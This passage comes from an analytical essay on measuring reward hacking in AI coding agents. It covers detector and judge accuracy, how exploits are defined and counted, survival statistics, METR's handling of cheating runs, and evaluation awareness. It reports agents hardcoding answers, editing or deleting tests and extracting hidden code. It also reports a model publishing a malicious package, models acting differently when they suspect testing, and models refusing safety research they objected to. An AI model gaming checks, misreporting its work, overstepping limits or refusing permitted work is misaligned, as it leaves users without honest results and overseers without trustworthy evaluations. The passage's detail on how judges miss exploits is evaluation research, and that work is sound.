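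Nine of the problems are ambiguous, which means that their tests have defects like those in Gomez's study. These are the results for three commercial coding agents on the other 145, in per cent:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Hardcoded | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
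| Modified tests | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Deleted tests | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Heuristic | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |

Hardcoding was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

### What each detector caught

Across all 154 problems, the three agents produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of those four failed only one hidden test, so requiring at least two failures to count a run as an exploit would have excluded them.

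The paper's tables contain 14 reward hacks, of which the hidden tests caught seven. Of the other seven, four passed both the visible and hidden tests, and three failed the visible tests. A study that looks for exploits only among passing runs would miss those three.

Checking for changed files was worse at detecting reward hacking, because 13 of the 14 hacks were hardcoded answers in the agent's own file. On the unambiguous problems, the check flagged six Gemini runs, all of which submitted correct programs. Five had deleted the tests and one had edited them.

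The model judge did best. It was given the problem and the final code, but not the tests or the transcript. As the judge, GPT-5 flagged 12 of 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code. Three of those flags were false alarms, and it missed two reward hacks. The paper reports 12 true cases, but the flags and errors of all seven judges it compares fit a total of 11, as do its tables of agent behaviour. GPT-5 therefore appears to have found nine of the 11.

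Both misses were on a problem with a faulty test, which expected the answer "3 0" although the problem allowed only positive numbers. The agent had added a special rule to produce such answers. Without seeing the tests, the judge could easily take the rule for an honest mistake.

These figures probably overstate how well the judge performs. Human reviewers looked mainly at solutions that some automated method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would not count as a miss. Contest programs are also short, which probably makes them easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues point out that, in ImpossibleBench, judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

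A low false-alarm rate can still distort results when exploits are rare. If p is the true exploit rate, m the share of exploits that the judge misses and f the share of honest runs that it flags, the measured rate is:

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). METR measured that its judge missed 16.7% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. If nobody checked the flags from a judge with these error rates, the reported rate would be about 6.4%, and most of the flagged runs would be honest.

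### What the judge can see

A judge that reads only the final code can't detect what an agent did to other files. Gomez's study of reporting tools used GPT-4o as such a judge. In the study's main conditions, agents edited a test file in 95 runs, and Gomez reports that the judge did not flag 93 of them as reward hacking. A mechanical check found all 95 by comparing each test file's hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, at the start and end of the run. The check would miss an agent that edited a test, passed it and restored the original file before the run ended.

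Transcripts contain more evidence, but they also include the agent's account of its own actions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges that caught exploits usually quoted specific code, such as a list of hardcoded answers. Judges that missed exploits often accepted the agent's justification, or classed a deliberately hollow program as poor engineering. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the exploits in this collection. False alarms were less of a problem, as the judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest runs.

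Records from the machine that hosts the test don't depend on the agent's account. Zheng and colleagues report that their system, which uses such records, was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used an available exploit, while a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate. The size of this gap may not carry over to other detectors, because the transcript detector was weak. Of the 456 runs in their human-labelled collection, 69% contained an exploit, so if the test had the same mix, labelling every run as an exploit would have been 69% accurate.

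### Checking the judge against people

AgentPressureBench relied on GPT-5.4 to label rounds, and Chen and colleagues checked it against four human annotators on 216 rounds. All four labelled the same 56 rounds, and each labelled another 40 alone. On the shared rounds, their agreement was 0.754 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two people. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

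κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.754 is fairly good. GPT-5.4 matched the majority human label on 197 of 214 rounds (92.1%). It missed 15 exploits and raised two false alarms, which suggests that the study undercounts exploits. For the 160 rounds with one annotator, the majority label was that person's judgment alone.

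The miss rate is unclear because the paper does not give the number of exploits in the sample. It describes the 216 rounds as randomly selected. If most of the unflagged runs lasted all 30 rounds, the study had roughly 30,000 rounds, of which GPT-5.4 marked 1,107 as exploitative. A random sample of 216 would then contain about eight marked rounds, and the judge's 15 misses would outnumber the exploits it found. The sample may instead have included a larger share of suspicious rounds, in which case the judge would have missed a smaller share of the exploits.

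GPT-5.4 also reviewed only the rounds that a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, had flagged in a first screening. No one reviewed the exploits that GPT-5 mini missed, so they are absent from the total of 403 exploitative runs. *FrogNano* (2026) also used two stages, but the first applied simple rules. A model judge then reviewed the candidates, with instructions that most were false positives and that its job was to remove them. Rules can miss exploits too, but researchers can read the rules to see which kinds they would miss.

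The screen may have prevented many false alarms. Two false alarms in about 200 honest rounds is a rate of roughly 1%. If GPT-5.4 had judged every round separately at that rate, an honest 30-round run would have had a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one false alarm, and one is enough to make the whole run count as exploitative. The actual rate must have been much lower, at least for some agents, since none of LLaMA 3.3 70B's 102 runs was flagged.

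GPT-5.4 was also one of the 13 agents under test, so it judged its own code. Leniency towards itself can't have lowered its exploit rate much, because it labelled 97.1% of its own runs as exploitative. It could still have been too strict or too lenient with the other agents, and a second judge from another developer would help to show whether it was.

BaitBench used two such judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues found that the two models agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On the task that needed the most judgement, they agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa fell to 0.52. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 72% of that task's runs by chance, because both gave one label to most runs. They disagreed about how large an improvement had to be to count as more than noise.

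Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Each matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases. They agreed in 23 of these, but matched the human label in only 18 of the 23. Prasad and colleagues caution that the cases were a targeted check of disagreements, so they don't give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

### Acts and outcomes

People who agree on what an agent did can still disagree about whether it was an exploit. An *act-based* label depends on the agent's action, such as editing the tests, while an *outcome-based* label depends on whether that action caused a program to pass when it should have failed.

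One of EvilGenie's ambiguous problems shows how act-based and outcome-based definitions differ. Given a number N, the program must find whole numbers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, M can be 1 and A can be any positive whole number within the limit, because every whole number is a multiple of 1. The test accepts only A = 20250126. Suppose an agent writes a correct program that prints A = 2, fails the test, and changes the test to accept any valid pair. This is an exploit under an act-based definition, because the agent edited the tests, but not under an outcome-based one, because the program is correct.

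Gomez used an act-based definition that counts any edit to a test file or any hardcoded answer as an exploit. An audit of the 95 runs with test-file edits found that the submitted program was correct in 70. In ten, an incorrect program passed because of the edit, and the other 15 were failures or cases the audit could not settle. The table compares Gomez's exploit counts with the counts if edits qualified only when they produced a confirmed undeserved pass. Both rows include hardcoded answers.

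| Definition | No intervention | Reporting tool and written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Act-based | 85 (23.6%) | 19 (5.3%) |
| Outcome-based for edits | 52 (14.4%) | 7 (1.9%) |

The intervention works under either definition, but the ranking of models changes. With no intervention, Grok 4.5 had an exploit rate of 37.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex had 22.2%. All of Grok's edits accompanied correct programs, and excluding those edits lowers its rate to 20.0%. GPT-5.3 Codex only hardcoded answers, so its rate stays at 22.2%. The available tools may also have affected the act-based ranking, since the three OpenAI models did not have the text-editing tool and made only one of the 95 edits.

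Gomez prefers the act-based definition because researchers can fix it before the analysis and apply it without deciding which programs are correct. It also matches the written policy, which prohibits changing the tests whatever the result. This second reason is weaker for the runs with no intervention, because their prompt contained no such rule. An outcome-based definition is better for measuring how far exploits inflate a score, but it leaves out runs in which the agent changed the tests and its program happened to be correct. Agents mentioned the edit in their submitted answer in only three of the 95 runs, so a user would usually not have known about it.

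### Why capability trends can point in opposite directions

Results from SpecBench and AgentPressureBench seem to conflict on capable models. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, but Chen and colleagues found that agents with better hidden scores exploited more, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

SpecBench measures a score gap, which can also come from programs that don't fully work but don't game the tests. AgentPressureBench counts runs that a judge labelled as exploitative, whatever the difference in scores. One measure can therefore be high while the other is low. In a default run on the Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private. This was a clear exploit, but the gap was only 3 points. The human-supervised C compiler described earlier had a gap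 of 14.5 points without any gaming of SpecBench's tests.

Both trends could hold for the same models. Suppose an exploit always produces a gap of 90 points. A weak model exploits the tests in 2% of runs, and its honest programs have an average gap of 40 points. A strong model exploits the tests in 10% of runs, but its honest programs have an average gap of 10 points.

- Weak model: 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 40 = 41 points
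- Strong model: 0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 10 = 18 points

The strong model exploits the tests five times as often as the weak one, but its average gap is less than half as large. SpecBench's results fit this pattern, since deliberate exploits were rare and the weaker models had more programs whose features worked separately but not together. In AgentPressureBench, however, copied answers account for more of the gap, and the GPT models, which exploited most, also had a large difference between public and private scores.

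This explains how both results can be true, but it doesn't show that stronger models generally exploit more. In EvilGenie, which also labels conduct, Anthropic's reasoning models exploited less as they became more capable. A stronger model can solve more of those problems honestly, so it has less need to cheat. In AgentPressureBench, the user kept asking for improvement until the public score was perfect, and honest work could seldom achieve a perfect score. Gabor and colleagues also warn that the decline in EvilGenie may only mean that exploits now occur on harder tasks than their benchmark contains.

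### Borderline cases

Code can look like an exploit without being one. In one EvilGenie solution, the program calculated the correct answer, then compared it with a list of expected values, such as 33.4, to decide how many decimal places to print. The tests required a particular number of decimal places but followed no clear rule. The GPT-5 judge flagged the program because it contained expected outputs. Gabor and colleagues overruled the judge because the list affected only the formatting.

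Deleting the tests can't raise a score that the agent has already earned, but it is strange behaviour, and a user who wanted to keep the tests would object to it. Gemini planned the deletion from the start in one run, and the researchers attribute the habit to training that taught the model to clean up its own test files.

Whether heuristics count as reward hacking affects the results most. The GPT-5 judge labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% with heuristics included. Heuristics are hard to classify because the same code could come from an agent that ran out of time and submitted its best partial solution, or from one that studied the tests and wrote just enough to pass them. In three cases, a Claude heuristic passed even the hidden tests. The judge's instructions add to the difficulty because many programs would fit both their description of reward hacking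 (returning fixed outputs for known test inputs) and their description of a heuristic that "may be valid optimization" (recognising test patterns and returning precomputed answers).

Tuning on public data is harder to classify because developers routinely try several settings and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. AgentPressureBench's default prompt did not forbid it, and the study counted it as an exploit in the main experiment but not in the pilot. The tuning label applied to 14.7% of the Claude models' exploitative rounds and 2.0% of the GPT models', so excluding it would affect the two families differently. Some of these rounds also had another label and would still count as exploitative, so the published totals don't show how many runs would change category.

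The same code would violate the study's explicit ban. If researchers record the action, the rule in force and the effect on the score separately, readers who disagree with the definition can recount the runs.

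## From rounds and runs to rates

After labelling every round, researchers still have to choose what to count. In AgentPressureBench, the same labels support four very different rates:

| Unit | Units with an exploit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 1,107 of roughly 30,000 | about 4% |
| Run | 403 of 1,326 | 30.4% |
| Agent | 12 of 13 | 92.3% |
| Task | 34 of 34 | 100% |

The number of rounds is the rough estimate from the previous section. The task figure is the least informative, although it sounds the most alarming. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, so each task had 39 chances to produce an exploit. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing one, about 98% of tasks would have at least one exploit.

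The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between models. Chen and colleagues report exploits in 61.0% of GPT runs and 27.3% of Claude runs. But exploitative runs averaged 1.83 exploitative rounds for GPT and 4.87 for Claude, which makes about 112 exploitative rounds per 100 GPT runs and 133 per 100 Claude runs. Most exploitative GPT runs ended early at a perfect score, so the round count depends partly on the stopping rule.

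A rate per run also needs a cutoff round. With the default prompt in the smaller pressure experiment, 9 of 12 runs contained an exploit by round 5, and all 12 did by round 30.

Rates from ordinary use have a different denominator, the number of tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in 0.251% of real coding tasks taken from its employees, or about one in 400. If the tasks were independent, someone who delegated 400 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one such incident.

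### How a small risk per round adds up

Let h(n) be the chance that a run has its first exploit in round n, given that it was clean until then. Statisticians call this the hazard. The share of runs still clean after n rounds is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

The share with at least one exploit is 1 − S(n). If the hazard is the same number p in every round, this becomes the formula applied earlier to AgentPressureBench:

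1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each round has a 3% chance of containing an exploit, about 26% of runs contain one after 10 rounds (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and about 60% after 30 rounds (1 − 0.97³⁰). Two studies of the same agent could therefore report 26% and 60% only because one allowed more rounds.

The shorter formula assumes that the chance stays constant and that rounds are independent. Both assumptions can easily fail. A disappointing score may give the agent a new reason to look for an exploit, and an agent that read the scorer's files in round 3 may still have notes on them in round 8.

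The formula also fails when tasks differ in risk. Suppose half the runs are on tasks where the agent never exploits anything, and the other half have a 6% chance of an exploit per round. The average chance in round 1 is still 3%, but only 42% of runs contain an exploit after 30 rounds. Among runs with no exploit so far, the hazard falls from 3% in round 1 to 0.9% in round 30, because most of the riskier runs have already had one. A researcher who saw only the falling rate might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more careful.

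Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured how much risk can vary, using 84,540 trials of a simple game based on the marshmallow test from psychology. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the game, or wait. Agents that waited to the end received two.

Agents gave in at the first step in 6.2% of runs. A constant hazard of 6.2% would predict that 72% would give in by step 20, but only 17.6% did. After the first step, the average hazard was about 0.7%. (The 17.6% seems to be an average over the experimental conditions. Counting every valid run equally gives 16.6%.)

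Models also differed in when they gave in. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly gave in early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both an early and a late peak. These are small or old models in a game without code, so the results don't measure exploit rates in software. But they show why a rate from the first few rounds can poorly predict the rate over the next twenty.

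### Runs that end without an exploit

A run that ends after round 5 without an exploit doesn't show whether the agent would have used one in round 6. Statisticians call such a run censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before it ends, and they handle it with survival analysis, which also applies here.

In an invented example, four of six runs had their first exploit at rounds 2, 4, 4 and 7. The other two stopped without an exploit, one after round 5 and one after round 10. The goal is to estimate the share of runs that would have had an exploit by round 7 if none had stopped early.

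The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the hazard in each round from the runs that were still clean and still going, then multiplies the chances of staying clean:

| Round | Runs still clean and going | First exploits | Share staying clean in this round | Estimated share clean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 50% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 25% |

The run that stopped after round 5 counts in the first two rows but not after, so only two runs remain at round 7. An estimated 75% of runs would have an exploit by round 7.

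Dividing the four exploitative runs by six gives 67%, but this assumes that the run that stopped at round 5 would have stayed clean through round 7. Leaving that run out gives 4 of 5, or 80%, but ignores its five clean rounds. Kaplan-Meier in effect counts the stopped run as half an exploit, because one of the two runs that continued had an exploit. This gives 4.5 of 6, or 75%.

In the invented data, the mean first exploit round among the four exploitative runs is 4.25, but this ignores the two clean runs. Bogdanov and colleagues instead report a restricted mean, the average number of steps before the event, up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 10 rounds, the restricted mean for the invented data is 5.9.

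All of this assumes that runs that stopped early would have behaved like those that continued. A fixed limit on the number of rounds doesn't violate this assumption, because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. Crashes might violate it if agents whose programs crash are also struggling and more likely to cheat. Fail-stop scoring, as in EvoCode-Bench, clearly violates it, because it ends a run as soon as the agent fails a test.

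If the run that ended at round 5 stopped because an honest program had earned a perfect score, the agent had nothing left to gain from an exploit. For a user whose workflow would also stop there, 4 of 6 is the right figure. Kaplan-Meier instead estimates what would happen if the agent had to keep going.

With enough runs, researchers can also estimate how models and prompts affect the hazard. Bogdanov and colleagues used this model:

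log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α(t) + Xβ

The term α(t) gives each step its own baseline risk, X describes the model and the experimental condition, and β measures their effects. A software testbed could use the same equation by treating each round as a step, which would avoid assuming that the risk is constant across rounds.

### Small numbers and zero counts

One of 12 runs under AgentPressureBench's explicit ban contained an exploit, a rate of 8.3%. The usual textbook 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −7% to 24%. The method fails here because a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

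The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With an observed rate p̂ in n runs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Under the ban, one of 12 runs contained an exploit, which gives a confidence interval of about 1.5% to 35% for the exploit rate. So the ban may have nearly eliminated exploits or left them in a third of runs. Under the softer reminder, 9 of 12 runs contained an exploit, and the interval is 47% to 91%. The intervals don't overlap, so the ban probably worked better.

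A count of zero needs an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of no exploits in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

Zero exploits in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. With 100 clean runs the bound is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result of this kind from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave agents difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Even 20 runs would be enough to show the improvement, but 20 runs with no violations would still allow a true rate of up to 14%. For a model that will work on millions of tasks, the difference between 14% and 0.1% matters more than the drop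 from 48%.

### Rounds and runs that belong together

These intervals assume that observations are independent, but rounds in the same run are not. In the date program extended to ten rounds, a single decision to memorise answers affected eight of the rounds. Counting those as eight independent observations would make the interval much too narrow.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) dealt with this in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, a study of conversations in which nine models were challenged up to eight times on an answer they had first got right. The data covered 36,951 turns, but they clustered standard errors by conversation in one of their main statistical models. They also put each conversation entirely in either the training data or the test data.

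Runs on the same task are also related, because a task may offer an obvious exploit or none. In the capability tests reported in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A standard formula shows how much information such repetition adds. If each task has m runs and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task, then:

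effective number of runs = total runs / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 0.67. Sixty runs, six on each of ten tasks, would then give about as much information as 14 independent runs. Adding tasks would improve the estimate far more than adding runs per task.

Grouping runs by task has the largest effect when no exploits are observed. Suppose an agent has no exploits in 120 runs, ten on each of 12 tasks. If the runs are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its exploit rate is 2.5%. If the task alone determines whether the agent cheats, there are only 12 independent observations and the bound is 22%.

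A simple remedy is to calculate one rate per task and use the spread of those rates to estimate the uncertainty. Researchers can also resample whole tasks, with all their runs, and see how much the overall rate changes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) draws on work in economics about when standard errors need adjusting for groups. None of these methods can correct for a narrow choice of models. An interval around AgentPressureBench's 30.4% describes a mixture of 13 particular agents, whose individual rates range from 0% to 97.1%. A different selection of agents could give a very different interval.

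### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's 50% time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI capability, changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how exploitative runs were treated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete in half its attempts. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

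To estimate it, METR fits a curve to an agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/H)^β )

H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = H, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The suite used for GPT-5.6 Sol has 228 tasks, up from 170 before METR (2026) enlarged it in January. METR makes six runs per task. Programs and people flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then check.

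METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies that the task prohibits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

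METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR warns that none of these numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The choice also affects the model's rank. As The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol falls below it with the first method and far above it with the third. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the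 review changed none of its conclusions.)

### Why dropping runs biases the result

Dropping the disputed runs may look like a neutral compromise, but agents don't cheat at random. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on long tasks and would solve 30 of them honestly. It cheats in 60 of the other 70 and fails in the remaining 10:

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%.
- If it counts as success, the rate is 90%.
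- If researchers drop the 60 runs, the rate is 30 of 40, or 75%.

The agent's honest success rate is 30%. Dropping the runs where it cheated more than doubles that figure because it cheated only where honest work would have failed. If it had cheated in 60 random runs instead, 12 of the remaining 40 would be honest successes. Dropping the cheating runs would then give the correct 30%, while counting them as failures would give only 12%. Researchers usually can't tell which case they have. If they have caught all the cheating, the honest success rate should lie between the results of the first and second methods, apart from random variation.

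Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and there were few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Without failures on long tasks, there is little data to determine where the agent's success rate falls off, so the upper limit can reach 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

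A shortage of long tasks causes wide intervals even without this problem. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on some of the hardest tasks and that its interval was 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 4.7 times the lower one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 13 times for Opus 4.6, and almost 900 times for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating runs are dropped.

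METR revised its measurements again in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but they don't help decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

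Excluding runs can distort exploit rates too. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain an exploit, and 10 of those exploits crash the scorer. A researcher who discards crashed runs as technical failures will report 10 of 90, or 11%, instead of 20%.

### What a report should state

A reader needs at least six facts to interpret an exploit rate:

- **Runs.** The number for each agent, task and condition. "100 runs" could mean one run on each of 100 tasks or 50 on each of two.
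- **Rounds.** The maximum, the number that agents actually played, and what counts as a round.
- **Stopping rule.** What ends a run, and how many runs ended for each reason and when. Without this, nobody can tell a clean 30-round run from one that crashed in round 2.
- **Exclusions.** Which runs the researchers dropped and why, with the result under other reasonable treatments. METR's three figures are a good example.
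- **Harness.** The program, its version, the tools and the full prompts. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.
- **Model version.** The exact identifier, date and settings. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, so the product name alone would not identify the model tested.

The interval also needs an explanation. According to an author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. They should also avoid symmetric bars that include impossible values, such as the −7% above. For a multi-round testbed, the explanation should include whether the calculation grouped rounds by run and runs by task.

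If researchers also publish one row of data per round, with the task, run, agent, visible and hidden scores, exploit label, and reason for stopping, readers can recalculate the rate for a different unit or cutoff.

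## Whether agents notice that they are being tested

Even a correctly calculated exploit rate may show only how an agent behaves in tests. Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If the agent acts on that recognition, it may behave differently in real work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

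### Recognising a test and acting on it

An agent that believes researchers are watching may follow the rules more closely, so the testbed would understate how often it cheats. It may instead break the rules more often because nothing seems to be at stake. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. An agent may also notice the test without changing its behaviour.

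*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from being inclined to act on that recognition. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, one model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates suspicion that a user is testing the model's ability from suspicion that the user is testing its limits. In that paper, Qwen3-32B's rate of compliance with requests from a safety dataset was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model thought its ability was being tested. A software testbed with a visible score looks much like a test of ability, so an agent that suspects a test might try harder to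 raise the score.

### What gives a testbed away

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) has an agent run the life support of a simulated lunar habitat for up to 24 shifts, and lists the cues that showed that the habitat was simulated. Equipment readings started at zero because the life-support plant had never run. Crew members had placeholder names, and two readings in one shift carried the same timestamp. One agent recognised the simulator from its sensor names. Another read files outside its workspace and found the attack labelled as test material. In response, Habdank ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over, put in realistic names and dates, made each tool call advance the clock and restricted the workspace.

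Software testbeds have similar cues:

| Cue | Can researchers remove it? |
|---|---|
| A project history with a single entry | Partly. They delete the real history because it contains the fix, and a convincing replacement takes work |
| Placeholder names and identical file dates | Yes |
| Online services that fail or give invented replies | Partly. The sandbox has to block the real services, so someone must build stand-ins |
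| The name of a known benchmark in a file or folder | Yes, but the model may still remember the task from training |
| Contradictory tests, or answers left beside the task | No, if the study is about how agents respond to them |

Closing a leak can therefore create a new cue, since an old project with no history looks odd.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from details such as fake-looking tool output, from *task-driven* awareness, which comes from what the agent has to do. Task-driven awareness is a smaller problem if the same tasks are equally common in real work, because the agent would be just as suspicious there. This reasoning doesn't apply to planted answer folders, which are rare in real projects.

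A more realistic environment may not reduce test awareness much if the task is implausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing the system prompt's instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated this awareness.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

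Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied whether a model used as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the evaluator, plays the user and invents the output of the target model's tool calls. These invented outputs often looked fake, so the team intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to its model and built scaffolding (a system prompt and a fixed set of tools) that imitates Claude Code. In each scenario, the target had to change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, for example by generating training data to make that model less protective of its own survival. The researchers varied the goal, the method,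 whether the work would change the target itself, and whether the target worked alone.

To find out what gave the tests away, they compared three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Real work by institute staff | Real Claude Code |
| Re-creation | The same work, summarised by a language model | Test scaffolding |
| Sabotage | Research with an opportunity for sabotage | Test scaffolding |

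The deployment and re-creation sets contain the same tasks, so a model that can tell them apart is probably responding to something in the environment. If it can distinguish the deployment set from the sabotage set but not from the re-creation set, it is more likely responding to the task.

Souly and colleagues measured spontaneous awareness by having a language model search the transcripts for mentions of testing, then having people check what it flagged. To measure prompted awareness, they showed the target two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be from an evaluation. They also tested this by loading a transcript as if it were the target's own conversation and asking it at the end whether the conversation had been a test.

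The scaffolding hid the environment fairly well. When models compared deployment transcripts with re-created ones, the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models scored below 50%. (According to the summary, all models struggled with this comparison, but the team did not run it on GPT-5.) A score well below 50% would also be a problem, because it would mean that the model could tell the two sets apart but mislabelled them. Sonnet 4.5 produced all the deployment transcripts, whereas each judging model produced its own re-creations, so the Opus models may have picked up on differences in style.

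All the models that compared the sabotage transcripts with real work could tell them apart. They often cited the high stakes as their reason, which suggests that the task itself made them aware of the test.

Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

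Petri's evaluator can also go back and try a different approach when the target becomes suspicious. If a target mentions a test in three attempts but not in the fourth, its awareness rate is 0% on the last attempt, 75% averaged over all four, and 100% if any mention counts. Souly and colleagues therefore measure all three.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but all those that people checked were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, usually because they objected to the research. The absence of sabotage is some evidence of good conduct, but these models could recognise the sabotage scenarios when asked. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

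### Making tests more realistic

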